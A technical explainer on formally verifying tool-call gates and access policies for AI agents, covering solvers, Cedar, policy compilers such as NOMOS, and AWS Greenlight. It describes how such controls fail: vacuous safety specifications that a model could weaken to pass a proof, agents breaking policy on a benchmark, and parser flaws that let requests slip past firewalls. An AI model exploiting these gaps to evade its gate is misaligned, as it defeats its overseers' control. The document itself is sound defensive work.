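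An invariant can also be idle, meaning that every policy satisfies it. Suppose a security team writes that the gate must deny termination if a machine's environment is "prod" AND "test", when they meant OR. A machine has only one environment, so the assumption never holds, and even a policy that allows everything satisfies the invariant. The solver can expose the mistake by checking whether the assumption alone can ever hold. Google's invariant passes this test because its assumption holds in four of the 16 settings. It places no requirement on the policy in the other twelve, so it cannot detect a gate that denies administrators.

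### Why the solver does not fill in the table

With n flags, the truth table has 2 to the power n rows. A hundred flags give about 10^30 rows, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need around 40 trillion years. Deciding whether a Boolean formula has a solution is NP-complete, which in practice means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly for every formula. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. For any known solver, some formulas of moderate size will take longer than anyone can wait.

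Solvers remain practical because they rarely need to check rows one at a time. In the query for the repaired workload policy, `NOT is_admin` and `NOT has_approval` force both flags to be false, which makes `is_admin OR has_approval` false. This rules out all 16 rows before the solver tries any value for `is_privileged` or `is_prod`. Fifty more flags about the workload would not have lengthened the search.

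When the rules force no more values, the solver guesses a value for one flag and follows the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it, adds a condition that excludes that combination, and backtracks. The new condition often rules out a large part of the remaining table.

Solvers check policies quickly in published tests. In Cutler and colleagues' test on three example applications, translating and solving an equivalence check took about 75 milliseconds on average. In Torlak's test, the typical query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 milliseconds to solve on a laptop-class processor, and the application with the most queries, 448, took seven seconds in total. None of the eight applications had more than 15 policies. The checks are fast enough to run on every change to a policy of ordinary size, but these figures are weak evidence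 about a company with thousands of policies.

### Numbers, text and groups

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers preserve connections between facts that are lost when each fact is a separate flag, such as the fact that a customer has only one tier. A theory is a set of rules for one kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. The solver first treats each comparison, such as `tier = "Gold"`, as a flag and looks for a setting of the flags that makes the formula true. It then uses the theories to check whether actual values could produce that setting. If both `tier = "Gold"` and `tier = "Platinum"` are set to true, no value of `tier` fits, so the solver adds the condition that they are never both true and continues searching.

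This allows checks over ranges too large to list. In another of Google's examples, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port above 1024 or a port of at most 80. The verifier returns only port 81 as a counterexample, although all 944 ports from 81 to 1024 are counterexamples. An engineer who adds a special case for port 81 will get another counterexample on the next run.

The solver can also find the overflow problem that Cedar's validator misses, because Cedar's translation treats whole numbers as 64-bit values and represents errors in rule evaluation. In the earlier payment example, if the invariant is that the gate never allows a payment above 1,000, an amount large enough to make `amount + fee` overflow is a counterexample.

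### Why Cedar's analysis always gives an answer

A question is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer. Boolean formulas are decidable because, in the worst case, the solver can try every row of the truth table. Policies about groups are harder because a company can have any number of teams inside other teams. Cedar requires that no team is its own ancestor. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a rule applies only if team A is in team B and team B is in team A. That can never happen, but a solver without Cedar's requirement will return it as a solution.

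Adding "for every team, the team is not its own ancestor" would exclude the loop between the teams, but "for every" statements make the problem undecidable in general, and the solver may then time out or return "unknown". Cedar's translator instead states the condition separately for each thing the policy mentions, such as the principal, the resource and perhaps a few named groups. In the example, it states that neither A nor B is its own ancestor, and that ancestors of an ancestor count as ancestors. This is enough to exclude the loop, and the formula remains decidable. The method works only because Cedar allows no general loops or recursive rules in its policies, which limits the number of things a policy can look at.

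Cutler and colleagues also claim that this translation is sound and complete. Soundness means that any property the analysis reports as holding does hold, and completeness here means that every counterexample it reports could really occur. Cutler and colleagues proved both on paper, and Torlak has since proved them for the full language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

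Completeness took extra work because the solver's answer describes infinitely many possible teams and may contain loops for teams the policy never uses. Torlak added a step that keeps the solver's answer for the teams the policy uses, gives all others no ancestors, and outputs a small, legal set of data as the counterexample. The proofs run to almost 22,000 lines, about ten times as long as the programs they cover. Writing them also exposed subtle bugs in how the translator simplified formulas and handled errors. Torlak then built five standard analyses on this work and proved them correct in one working day. They check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy's permissions include another's, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies have no allowed request in common.

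The proofs rest on three assumptions. The first is that the solver is correct. The second is that the version of the analysis AWS runs, which is written in the programming language Rust, behaves like the Lean version that the proofs cover. AWS tests it against the Lean version every day. The third is that requests and data fit the schema and that every entity the policy mentions is present. This assumption is the most likely to fail, since Cedar does not check records against the schema by default. AWS claims that the results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production", but this is true only if the production data meets the third assumption.

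### Earlier analyzers

Researchers analyzed access policies long before AI agents could call tools. Much of this work concerned XACML, an older policy language written in XML. Cutler and colleagues describe two tools for analyzing XACML policies. Margrave, by Fisler and colleagues, used decision diagrams (compressed truth tables) to check properties and show what a policy change would affect. Hughes and Bultan translated policies into Boolean formulas for a solver. Each tool handled only part of XACML, and Hughes and Bultan's translation was neither sound nor complete.

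Amazon's Zelkova brought the method into everyday use. It translates the policies that control access to AWS accounts into SMT formulas to determine who can reach which resources, and according to Torlak it runs a billion times a day. Zelkova is sound but not complete, which means it doesn't miss any possible access but can report access that could never occur. For a security check, this is the safer kind of error. The AWS policy language is simpler than Cedar, with no nested conditions or hierarchy of groups, but it relies on text patterns that are hard to translate.

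Cedar's designers chose not to imitate Rego, a more expressive language, and sources dispute whether Rego supports similar proofs. Cutler and colleagues object that equivalence of Rego policies is undecidable. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) states that Rego's basis in Datalog, a logic programming language, makes proofs like Cedar's possible. Both claims can be true, because an analyzer could still prove properties of many particular policies even though no algorithm can decide equivalence for all of them.

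### When the verifier has no answer

CEL lies between Cedar and Rego in expressive power, and developers can extend it with their own functions. Suppose a policy allows a workload if `is_trusted(image)` is true, where `image` is the packaged program and `is_trusted` is ordinary code that looks up the program's publisher. The invariant is that the gate never allows a program from outside the company. Unless someone has described `is_trusted` to the solver in logic, the solver may treat the function as returning true for any input and report an outside program that passes, even though the real function might never return true for that program.

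Google's verifier tracks which results depend on functions like this and labels them "Inconclusive" instead of reporting a violation. Google says that every violation the verifier reports is therefore real and reproducible, but doesn't mention a machine-checked proof like Cedar's in the announcement. Google also says the label helps avoid false alarms in the automated checks that run on each code change. If an inconclusive result doesn't block the change, a policy can go into use with its invariant unproved, so a team that wants the proof has to treat "Inconclusive" as a failure.

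Nested data is also difficult to check, because CEL can compare lists of lists, and a statement about lists of any depth again needs "for every". To keep the solver from running forever, the verifier searches only to a depth that the user can set, so it may miss a difference that lies deeper. The result is therefore a proof only up to that depth. This hardly matters for most gates, because few tool calls have arguments nested more than a few levels deep.

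CEL can answer some questions without a solver, using less computation. Its logic has four values (true, false, error and unknown), so a program can evaluate a policy with some inputs left out. If `is_admin` is true and everything else in the workload policy is unknown, the result is still true, because an OR is true when any part of it is true. Google suggests using this to find out which requests a proposed change would certainly allow or deny. However, this method misses some results that a solver would find. For example, `is_prod OR NOT is_prod` is true for either value of the flag, but when `is_prod` is unknown, CEL returns unknown because both parts are unknown.

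### Solvers, tests and reviewers compared

One setting in 16 triggers the bug in Google's workload policy, so a thousand random tests would almost certainly find it. Random testing is less reliable when a violation requires many conditions at once. If a violation needs one particular setting of twelve flags, each random test has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it, and a thousand tests will miss it about 78% of the time.

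*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tested 832 small sets of clinical rules, each against a safety property, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. In 612 of the sets, some input or sequence of events broke the property. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for a company that provides medical and social services.

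| Method | Violations found, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 sound rule sets | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | 612 | 0 | 3 milliseconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 4 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |

Random testing found every violation that depended on at most four conditions or events, but only 56.5% of those that depended on six. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the rule sets and found 16 of 20 violations by majority vote. They also did worst on the violations that depended on the most conditions or events.

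The language model did as well as the solver, which the authors had not expected. Its score was perfect, but only on a sample, and the study's margin of error allows for a miss rate of up to about 0.6%. A model also cannot show that it has considered every input. But for finding bugs in rule sets of this size, speed and cost are the only reasons the experiment gives to prefer the solver. The experiment also did not test solvers where they are most needed. The authors established the right answers by trying every input or exploring every reachable state up to a limit, so all of their rule sets were small enough to check without a solver.

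They also encoded three published medical guidelines. One, for babies with a fever, covers 1,696 combinations of age and test results. The solver proved that the faithful version never sends home a baby who meets one of the guideline's danger criteria. The authors then left out one blood test, as a careless programmer might, and the solver returned a case that a doctor can judge without reading any logic: a 22-day-old with a dangerously high white-cell count whom the rules would discharge.

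During the study, the authors found that their own verifier had briefly reported a timeout as "holds". They confirmed every counterexample by running the policy on it, which is easy to do. When the solver returns "unsatisfiable", there is no case to run, so an error in the software around the solver can be mistaken for a proof.

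## Turning written policies into formulas

A solver compares formulas with formulas, so it cannot check a formula against an English sentence. A person or a model first has to decide what the sentence means, and ordinary policy sentences leave much unspecified. The airline policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, requires the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. If the agent announces two changes and the user replies "yes", that could cover both or only the first. Yu and colleagues counted violations in the same recorded conversations under both readings. An agent with no gate broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each one needed a separate "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" covered everything announced. Either reading can be written as a formula, and a solver could prove that a gate enforces it.

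Language models now draft many of these formulas, because most people who write company policies aren't trained to write formal rules. A program can easily find some of the models' mistakes, but others look like sensible rules until somebody compares them with what the company wanted.

### From a clause to a rule

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, is a good place to see these mistakes because its developers counted them. Before the compiler runs, a person prepares a vocabulary of conditions, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`. Each condition comes with a short program that computes it, a list of the tools that can satisfy it, and a list of the arguments it reads. Three τ²-bench domains needed 34 conditions between them. The compiler then works in four passes:

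1. Parse. Ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. Extract. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. A candidate names a condition from the vocabulary and the tools it applies to. The model does this five times, because its output varies even at the setting that should make it most repeatable.
3. Check. Ordinary code compares each candidate with the list of tools and the prepared tables, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. The five samples vote on the rest, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
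4. Emit. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it enforces, and a report of every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model can only write rules of the form "block when this condition holds". Yu and colleagues first let it phrase rules freely, but in one domain some candidate rules were reversed, blocking the case that the policy permitted. Those errors disappeared once the model had to use the fixed form.

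For example, the model turns the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a proposed rule that blocks the tool `update_reservation_flights` when `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The third pass confirms that the condition is in the vocabulary, that the tool exists, that the tool takes the reservation number needed to check the condition, and that no other rule requires the opposite. The rule then goes into the gate.

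### Rules that cannot work

The model produced 79 candidates for the airline policy, of which 29 had structural defects, and 53 for the retail policy, of which 7 did. Candidates with structural defects named real tools but could not work as intended.

| Defect | Airline | Retail | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Exempt that tool |
| The rule demands confirmation for mere lookups | 5 | 0 | Limit it to tools that change something |
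| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Detach the rule from that tool |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Reject |
| The rule covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Reject |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 | |

The final set had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Most of the drop from 79 airline candidates to 10 came from merging duplicates, because five samples of the same policy mostly repeat one another. The checks rejected 24 candidates, the vote removed 3 more, and the other 52 merged into the 10 final rules.

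None of the defects was an invented tool, the error one might expect from a language model. The problem persisted when Yu and colleagues used a larger, frontier model for the extraction, and six of its 91 candidates read arguments that their tools did not have. One rule in the output required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tool. The rule covered all 14 airline tools, so the gate would have refused every call. NOMOS repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, and the repeat check removed the rule.

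The retail policy's reasonable instruction to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation caused a similar problem. The model turned it into a rule that blocks every tool until the user is authenticated. But an agent in this domain can authenticate a customer only by looking up the customer's ID, either from an email address or from a name and zip code, and the rule blocks both lookup tools. Under that rule, the agent could never help a customer. The vote doesn't catch this mistake because the model made it repeatedly, and when Yu and colleagues switched the check off, the rule reached the gate.

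The repair takes one subtraction on sets:

`guarded tools = guarded tools − tools that can satisfy the condition`

The rule still blocks everything else until the user is authenticated. Like this rule, all the checks in the table test whether a name is in a list or whether two lists overlap, so they need no solver and take milliseconds.

A solver could easily have missed this defect. For each tool, the faulty policy amounts to `allow = authenticated`. A check for policies that deny everything would pass it, because the formula allows the call whenever `authenticated` is true. But the flag can never become true, and the formula doesn't describe how flags change. That information is in the prepared table of which tools satisfy which conditions. A solver could use the table too, but only if somebody encoded it.

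The NOMOS check tests one rule at a time, so it can miss deadlocks between rules, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one rule blocks the customer search until the agent has found an order, and another blocks the order search until the agent has found the customer. Neither rule blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition, so both pass, yet the agent can never use either search. Yu and colleagues wrote a two-rule file with this kind of deadlock, using their own vocabulary, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error.

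A program could also close the gap without a solver, at least for conditions that stay true once satisfied. It could list the tools available at the start, add the tools those unlock, and repeat until the list stops growing. Any tool not on the final list is deadlocked.

### Rules that work but mean something else

A rule can pass all of these checks and still misstate the policy. While developing NOMOS on a telecom policy, Yu and colleagues compiled a clause that requires the agent to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that blocks payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. The condition and the tool both exist, and the arguments fit. The formula is also consistent and allows some requests, so it would pass a solver's general checks too. Only an invariant or a required action that stated the clause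 correctly could expose the error, and whoever wrote it would need to have read the clause correctly.

Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the new rules to each tool call in old conversations where an agent had completed its task without a gate. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had attached the same condition to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. It therefore makes sense to remove the rule from payment requests and keep it for phone lines.

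The replay flags a rule for a given tool if it refuses at least 90% of the calls in successful conversations. A stricter test, which flagged only rules that refused every call, would have missed the payment rule because it allowed two calls. The 90% threshold is also a matter of judgment. On the airline and retail policies, the highest refusal rate was five in six calls (83.3%), which is below the threshold. Yu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the gate requiring a fresh confirmation before each change, so the rule was a strict reading of the policy rather than an inverted one.

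The usefulness of a replay depends on the transcripts. An agent may have broken the policy while completing its task, so a refusal can be correct even when the task succeeded. The transcript also continues unchanged after a refusal, whereas a live agent might have asked the user for confirmation and tried again. A company about to deploy its first agent has no transcripts to replay.

The bigger limitation is that replaying successful conversations finds rules that block too much, but not rules that block too little or are missing. The compiled retail rules do not stop a refund to the wrong card or the exchange of an item for itself, although the policy covers both. Yu and colleagues also wrote retail rules by hand to measure violations independently of the compiler, and these rules missed cases under the same two clauses. A second language model's review of 160 sampled calls from both domains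 revealed the omissions. People also make translation mistakes, so a hand-written formula is not necessarily a reliable standard for judging a generated one.

Yu and colleagues use the basic-economy rule as their example of a successful compilation. It passed the checks, the vote and the replay, but even this rule turned out to block more than the policy sentence it was compiled from forbids.

### Having people check the meaning

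The most direct remedy is to have a person supervise the translation. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026), a language model helps translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver, with people guiding the process. The formulas refer only to a tool call's arguments and to facts the agent can observe. The solver, Z3, checks each planned call against them at run time, before the call is made, but does not prove anything about the policy itself.

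Human supervision takes time, though less than it used to. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for planning and checking agents' actions, reports that translating the policy for each of three benchmarks with a model's help took a few hours, most of it spent reading the policy and checking the output. The review was necessary because the model had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out.

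A few hours of review is manageable for one policy, but some companies have many. Help Net Security reports that LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants its agents to follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. If 2,000 policies took three hours each, the review would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Many of those policies are presumably shorter than a benchmark's rulebook, but they change, and each change needs another review.

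AWS has a related service, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a model's answers against formal rules and includes features that can make those rules easier to review. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links from each generated rule to its source passage, so a reviewer can compare the two. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes how the service also generates test questions with expected answers. The links help reviewers check rules for mistakes by the model that generated them, but are less help with clauses the model skipped, because a missing rule has no link. The test questions come from the same document as the rules, so a model that misread a sentence when writing a rule could misread it again when writing the test.

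### Reviewing a policy in small pieces

A reviewer who gets a finished policy of fifty rules has to work out how the rules interact. AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, avoids this by asking reviewers to approve small pieces before anyone writes the policy. It uses the approved pieces to calculate floors, which state what the policy must allow, and ceilings, which state the most it may allow.

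The first pieces declare the vocabulary, which can already contain a serious mistake. In the album-sharing example, one sentence lets band members download any track. A model might give each user a text field called `role` and translate the sentence as

`principal.role == "band member"`

This looks right, but it lets a member of any band download the album. The correct version asks whether the user belongs to the band that made this particular album:

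`resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)`

If the reviewer approves the first vocabulary, every later formula has to use it, including those that define the target. A solver would then prove that the policy meets the target, even though members of other bands could download the album. Vatsa and colleagues state that no later check can catch the error.

Next, AutoCedar maps how the sentences fit together, marking each one as either adding a way to get access or restricting the existing ways. For example, "The producer may also download any track" could mean that the producer needs no other qualification, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. "No one may download a track that is under embargo" has to restrict everyone, including the producer. If the document doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer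 for an answer.

The model then translates each condition separately, and the reviewer sees the result in plain English next to the original sentence. The model writes the policy only after the reviewer has approved every translation. If a solver finds that the policy breaks the target, the model receives the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, but it cannot change the target.

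In a test on 200 cases, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to an independently prepared one in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The procedure's guarantee depends on the reviewer, which may be another language model, as it was in the album example. Vatsa and colleagues call their coverage procedural, meaning that every sentence the map treats as a requirement has an approved formula, though that formula may still be wrong.

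### Using a model or a second translation as the check

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model as a judge from the start. The system reads the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the company's policy documents. Ordinary code builds a Cedar schema from the tool descriptions, and a language model drafts the rules. Two critics examine the draft. The first uses Cedar's tools to find syntax errors, names that are not in the schema, conflicting rules and rules that can never apply. The second is a language model that compares the rules with the original text. The drafting model revises the rules in response to both.

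The first critic's verdicts are reliable, but only the second critic compares the formulas with the English, and it can be wrong. Yu and colleagues have some evidence about such errors from a related task. They asked a strong model to judge whether individual tool calls broke a written policy, and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. In 30 of the 77 calls where the two disagreed, the model was wrong about facts that the transcript settled, such as whether a booking made 23 hours earlier was still within a 24-hour window.

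Mondl and colleagues tested their system on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. The generated policy covered more of these rules than the 23 another team had coded by hand, but neither coverage nor the reported block rates show whether it is accurate. On replayed runs of ordinary, non-adversarial tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write anything. The agents may have skipped required steps, since the rules that fired most often called for restating the patient's details and getting confirmation, or the rules may have been too strict. Finding out would require comparing the blocked calls with the written policy.

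Sondera (2026), the company where Mondl and colleagues work, said in a press release about the same research that a theorem prover checks every rule and that the rules blocked 99 of 99 unsafe write attempts in adversarial tests. In the paper, the 99 are all the adversarial runs that contained any write. A gate that blocks nearly every write in ordinary work will also block nearly every dangerous one. The paper describes formal checks for conflicts and for rules that can never apply, but not for whether a rule matches the policy sentence it came from.

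A solver can contribute more if it has two translations to compare. Take the sentence about the producer again. Its two readings are `band OR producer` and `band AND producer`, and a request on which they differ is a solution to

`(band OR producer) AND NOT (band AND producer)`

One solution is a producer who is not in the band. The musician can then say, without reading any logic, whether that producer may download the album.

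*MANTRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to generating benchmarks for agents. The system has two formal descriptions, one of how the tools behave and one of the checks that an agent's calls should pass. A check might require an inventory lookup before the agent assigns a warehouse worker to an order. Z3 searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, on which the two descriptions conflict. When the researchers asked only for a sequence that satisfied one description and violated the other, Z3 found irrelevant violations, so they had to use a more targeted query.

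If the two descriptions conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, especially if the same model wrote them, because it may have misread the sentence the same way twice. NOMOS's vote has the same weakness, which is how the authentication rule received a majority.

### A specification that forbids nothing

The worst translation mistake is to write a safety rule that every action satisfies, because the proof then succeeds easily. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) makes it possible to see how this happens. It verifies the software that connects an AI model to its tools, treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it does depend on a safety predicate, a formula that is true when a step is acceptable.

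The proof uses an abstract model of the software, with a safety predicate Π_M, and a more concrete model of how it operates, with a predicate Π_I. It needs three facts:

1. Every step of the abstract model satisfies Π_M, whatever actions the AI chooses.
2. Every step of the concrete model matches some step of the abstract one.
3. Whenever Π_M is true of an abstract step, Π_I is true of the matching concrete step.

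Every step of the concrete model therefore satisfies Π_I. Suppose both predicates are "true". The first fact holds because "true" is true of every step, and the third holds because "true" implies "true". The second may still take a lot of work to prove, but it has nothing to do with safety. The proof that every action complies with the safety policy would pass a computer check, even though the agent could delete every production machine the company owns.

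This is a realistic danger when a language model writes the specification and also has to complete the proof, as in Moon and Varshney's system, because weakening the specification is an easy way to fix a failed proof. They try to prevent this by limiting what the model can see when it derives the safety properties, so that it can't write properties that are true by construction. Further checks reject specifications that are vacuous or don't separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior.

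Those checks might still pass a specification that omits a requirement, such as a limit on money transfers. Moon and Varshney include the safety policy among the things their theorem assumes are correct, along with the software that checks the proof.

### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight is a commercial product that combines several of these methods. A team selects documents such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. According to Help Net Security, automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. Once the rules are in use, Greenlight can propose updates based on the agent's recent activity, which the team must also approve.

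ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that Greenlight also infers unwritten rules. These rules have no source sentence, so a reviewer can only compare them with their own idea of what the company wants. Past behavior is an uncertain guide to the company's wishes, since logs record bad habits along with good ones.

A reviewer may approve a policy without seeing the rule that the gate enforces. DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* reports that Greenlight presents its proposals in ordinary language and generates the formal versions in the background, although developers can inspect them. The formal versions are in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released this year. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write, and he recommends having coding agents write them, according to Help Net Security's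 *Strands Box* (2026). An airline's customer-service manager would thus approve an English sentence while the gate enforces a formula that the manager probably can't read, and the approval would give little assurance if the two differed.

The preview of blocked calls is more helpful, because the manager can judge a list of real calls without knowing Dogwood. It resembles NOMOS's replay and has a similar weakness. Although the manager can see legitimate calls that a rule wrongly blocks, a rule that blocks too little produces a short list that looks fine unless the manager notices that a bad call is missing.

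In a keynote, AWS's Garman claimed that the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation. AWS also wrote in its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, that Greenlight's accuracy means companies can trust agents even with high-stakes tasks.

André Platzer, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, objected in IEEE Spectrum that nobody can ever know that a translation from English is right. Strictly speaking, he is correct, because proving two policies equivalent requires both to be formulas, and the original policy is an English sentence. Formalizing that sentence for the comparison produces a second formula, which could also be a wrong translation.

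Platzer's objection applies to every formal policy, including those experts write by hand, but it doesn't make all translations equally doubtful. A reviewer who has approved each condition separately, seen the cases where two readings differ, and looked through a month of blocked calls has good reason to trust the policy, though no proof that it is correct. The objection does refute Garman's claim about misinterpretation, because logic applies only after the interpretation is finished.

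Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, told Fortune that Greenlight should make it possible to verify all combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model, according to UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that he also said the proof covers only the policies and the system that an organization has specified and modeled. Each company has to decide for itself which outcomes matter and define their limits.

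Bice suggested that an airline could give its agent the rule never to leave a passenger stranded. Somebody still has to define "stranded". If it means having no onward booking, the gate will block the cancellation when a passenger asks for a refund and wants to go home by train. It will also let the agent move a passenger to a flight three days later, because that passenger still has a booking. Greenlight could prove that the agent never breaks this rule, even though the rule allows the three-day delay.

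## From a verified policy to a running gate

Suppose the airline has defined "stranded" exactly as it wants, and a solver has proved that its policy never leaves a passenger stranded. The program that runs the policy still has to read each call, evaluate the policy and pass allowed calls on to the booking system, and any of these steps can go wrong while the formula stays correct. The proof carries over to the running gate only if four more conditions hold:

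- The evaluator computes what the policy means. If a bug makes it skip some forbid rules, a correct policy won't help.
- The gate reads each request correctly. If the gate and the booking system interpret a reservation number differently, the gate checks one booking and the agent changes another.
- The policy in force is the version that the solver checked.
- Every call passes through the gate.

Mistakes in interpreting requests have caused vulnerabilities in several commercial firewalls. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) lists four, none of which came from a badly configured policy. In the OPNsense firewall, the list of pages each user could open was correct, but the code only checked whether a permitted page's name appeared somewhere in the web address. A user could add `?api/core/menu` to an address and reach the user-management page. A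 Palo Alto Networks firewall accepted a line in the request as evidence that the sender had logged in, although any sender could write that line. These flaws were in web interfaces for firewall administrators, but a gate for agents also has to interpret text that an attacker may have influenced.

### How AWS checked Cedar's evaluator

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two implementations of Cedar, one in Lean that serves as the specification and one in Rust for production. The Lean version has 1,673 lines and covers the evaluator (which decides whether one policy matches a request), the authorizer (which combines the results) and the validator. The Rust version has 15,693 lines because it adds optimizations, error messages and a parser.

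The team proved in Lean that a matching forbid rule always denies the request, that a request with no matching permit rule is never allowed, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. The hardest proof was of the validator's guarantee against type errors. While working on that proof and another showing that the validator always finishes, the team found four bugs in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs.

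These proofs don't cover the Rust code, so the team compares it with the verified version by differential random testing. A program generates millions of combinations of policies, data and requests, sends each to both versions, and reports any case where their results differ. The team also tests the Rust code directly, for example by printing a policy, reading it back in and comparing it with the original. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day.

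| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the validator | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean versions | 10 |
| Printing or formatting policies and reading them back | 8 |
| Running validated policies to look for type errors | 3 |

Testing found 21 of the 25 bugs. A disagreement between the two versions doesn't show which one is wrong. In one case the Lean specification was wrong because it rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. In another, the versions measured the length of a text differently, and the team dropped the feature because it confused users.

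Differential testing checks that the versions agree only on the inputs it generates. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed, two of them in the evaluator. One made the evaluator accept an invalid decimal number. The other was an incorrect implementation of `in`, and the generator never produced an input that exposed it. The termination policy uses `in` to check whether the requester is an operator, so the evaluator could have returned a wrong answer even if a solver had correctly verified the policy. AWS fixed both bugs before it released Cedar as open source.

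In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions the generator produced were just `true` or `false`, which exercise almost none of the evaluator. A newer generator reduced that share to 9.7%. The parser has no Lean version to compare it with. Because the tests start from well-formed policies, they missed some malformed policies that crashed the parser.

The tests are good evidence about ordinary requests but weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker will look for the odd inputs that a random generator rarely produces.

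AWS could have avoided the comparison by running the Lean version, which can be compiled to C. The Lean authorizer was faster in the tests, with a median of 6 microseconds per request compared with 10 for the Rust one. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and the generated C would have been hard to debug. The team also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but judged that the available tools could not yet handle it.

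### A gate with a proof about its C code

Iammongkol and colleagues generate the gate's code from its specification, which defines a data format. The gate packs the request, the user's session and the rules into a 75-byte block, which is valid in this format only if the rules allow the request. A tool called EverParse turns the format's definition into C code and proves that the code accepts exactly the valid blocks.

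The gate protects a web service. It has room for eight rules, and each rule lists a path, the permitted methods (such as GET for reading and POST for changing something), a minimum role and the required permissions. The decision is

`allow = (count < 50) AND (match_1 OR … OR match_8)`

`match = same_path AND method_permitted AND role ≥ minimum AND has_permissions`

where `count` is the number of requests that the session has made in the current minute. Suppose one rule lets administrators read and change `/api/policy`, and another lets operators read it. An operator who tries to change it fails the first rule on role and the second on method, so the gate denies the request.

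The main theorem states that for every policy, request and session, the C function accepts the packed block if and only if this formula is true. The function therefore never allows a request that the formula denies, and never denies one that the formula allows. The proof has two steps:

1. The C function accepts a block exactly when its bytes satisfy the format's constraints. A computer checked this step.
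2. If the block has the specified layout, those constraints amount to the formula. Iammongkol and colleagues proved this on paper, by substituting each field for its bytes.

The theorem covers every policy in the language, so an administrator can edit the rules without a new proof, but adding a path requires running the tools again. Unused rule slots contain a reserved path number that no request can have, so a gate whose eight slots are all empty denies everything.

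The policy language is small, however. It has no wildcards, and the decision doesn't depend on the body of the request. If an agent sent payments this way with the amount in the body, the gate could allow or refuse payments in general but could not limit them to 100. The proof also needs more memory as rules are added. Verifying 24 rules took about 21 gigabytes, and the attempt with 32 ran out of memory. Iammongkol and colleagues verified a larger set in groups of eight, but the code that combines the groups is unverified, and the deployed gate doesn't use that code.

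The theorem also assumes that EverParse and its solver are correct, the C compiler translates the code faithfully, the machine stores numbers in the expected byte order, and the permissions are independent of one another. The most specific assumption is that a short piece of handwritten code copies every field to the right place in the block.

The first two bytes of the block hold the user's role and the request count. In the structure from which the code copies them, the count comes first. If a programmer swapped the two, the computer-checked part of the proof would still be correct, but the gate would read the count as the role, and an operator's second request would pass the role check for administrators (role 2). The rate limit would also stop working, because the gate would compare the role with 50.

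This risk seems small. The copying code has no branches, so a few tests with a different value in every field would catch swapped fields, and Iammongkol and colleagues ran 46 tests on the production code.

 

The login component, which has no proof, is a larger practical risk. If it gives an operator the administrator's role, the gate will correctly evaluate the formula on the wrong role and let the operator in.

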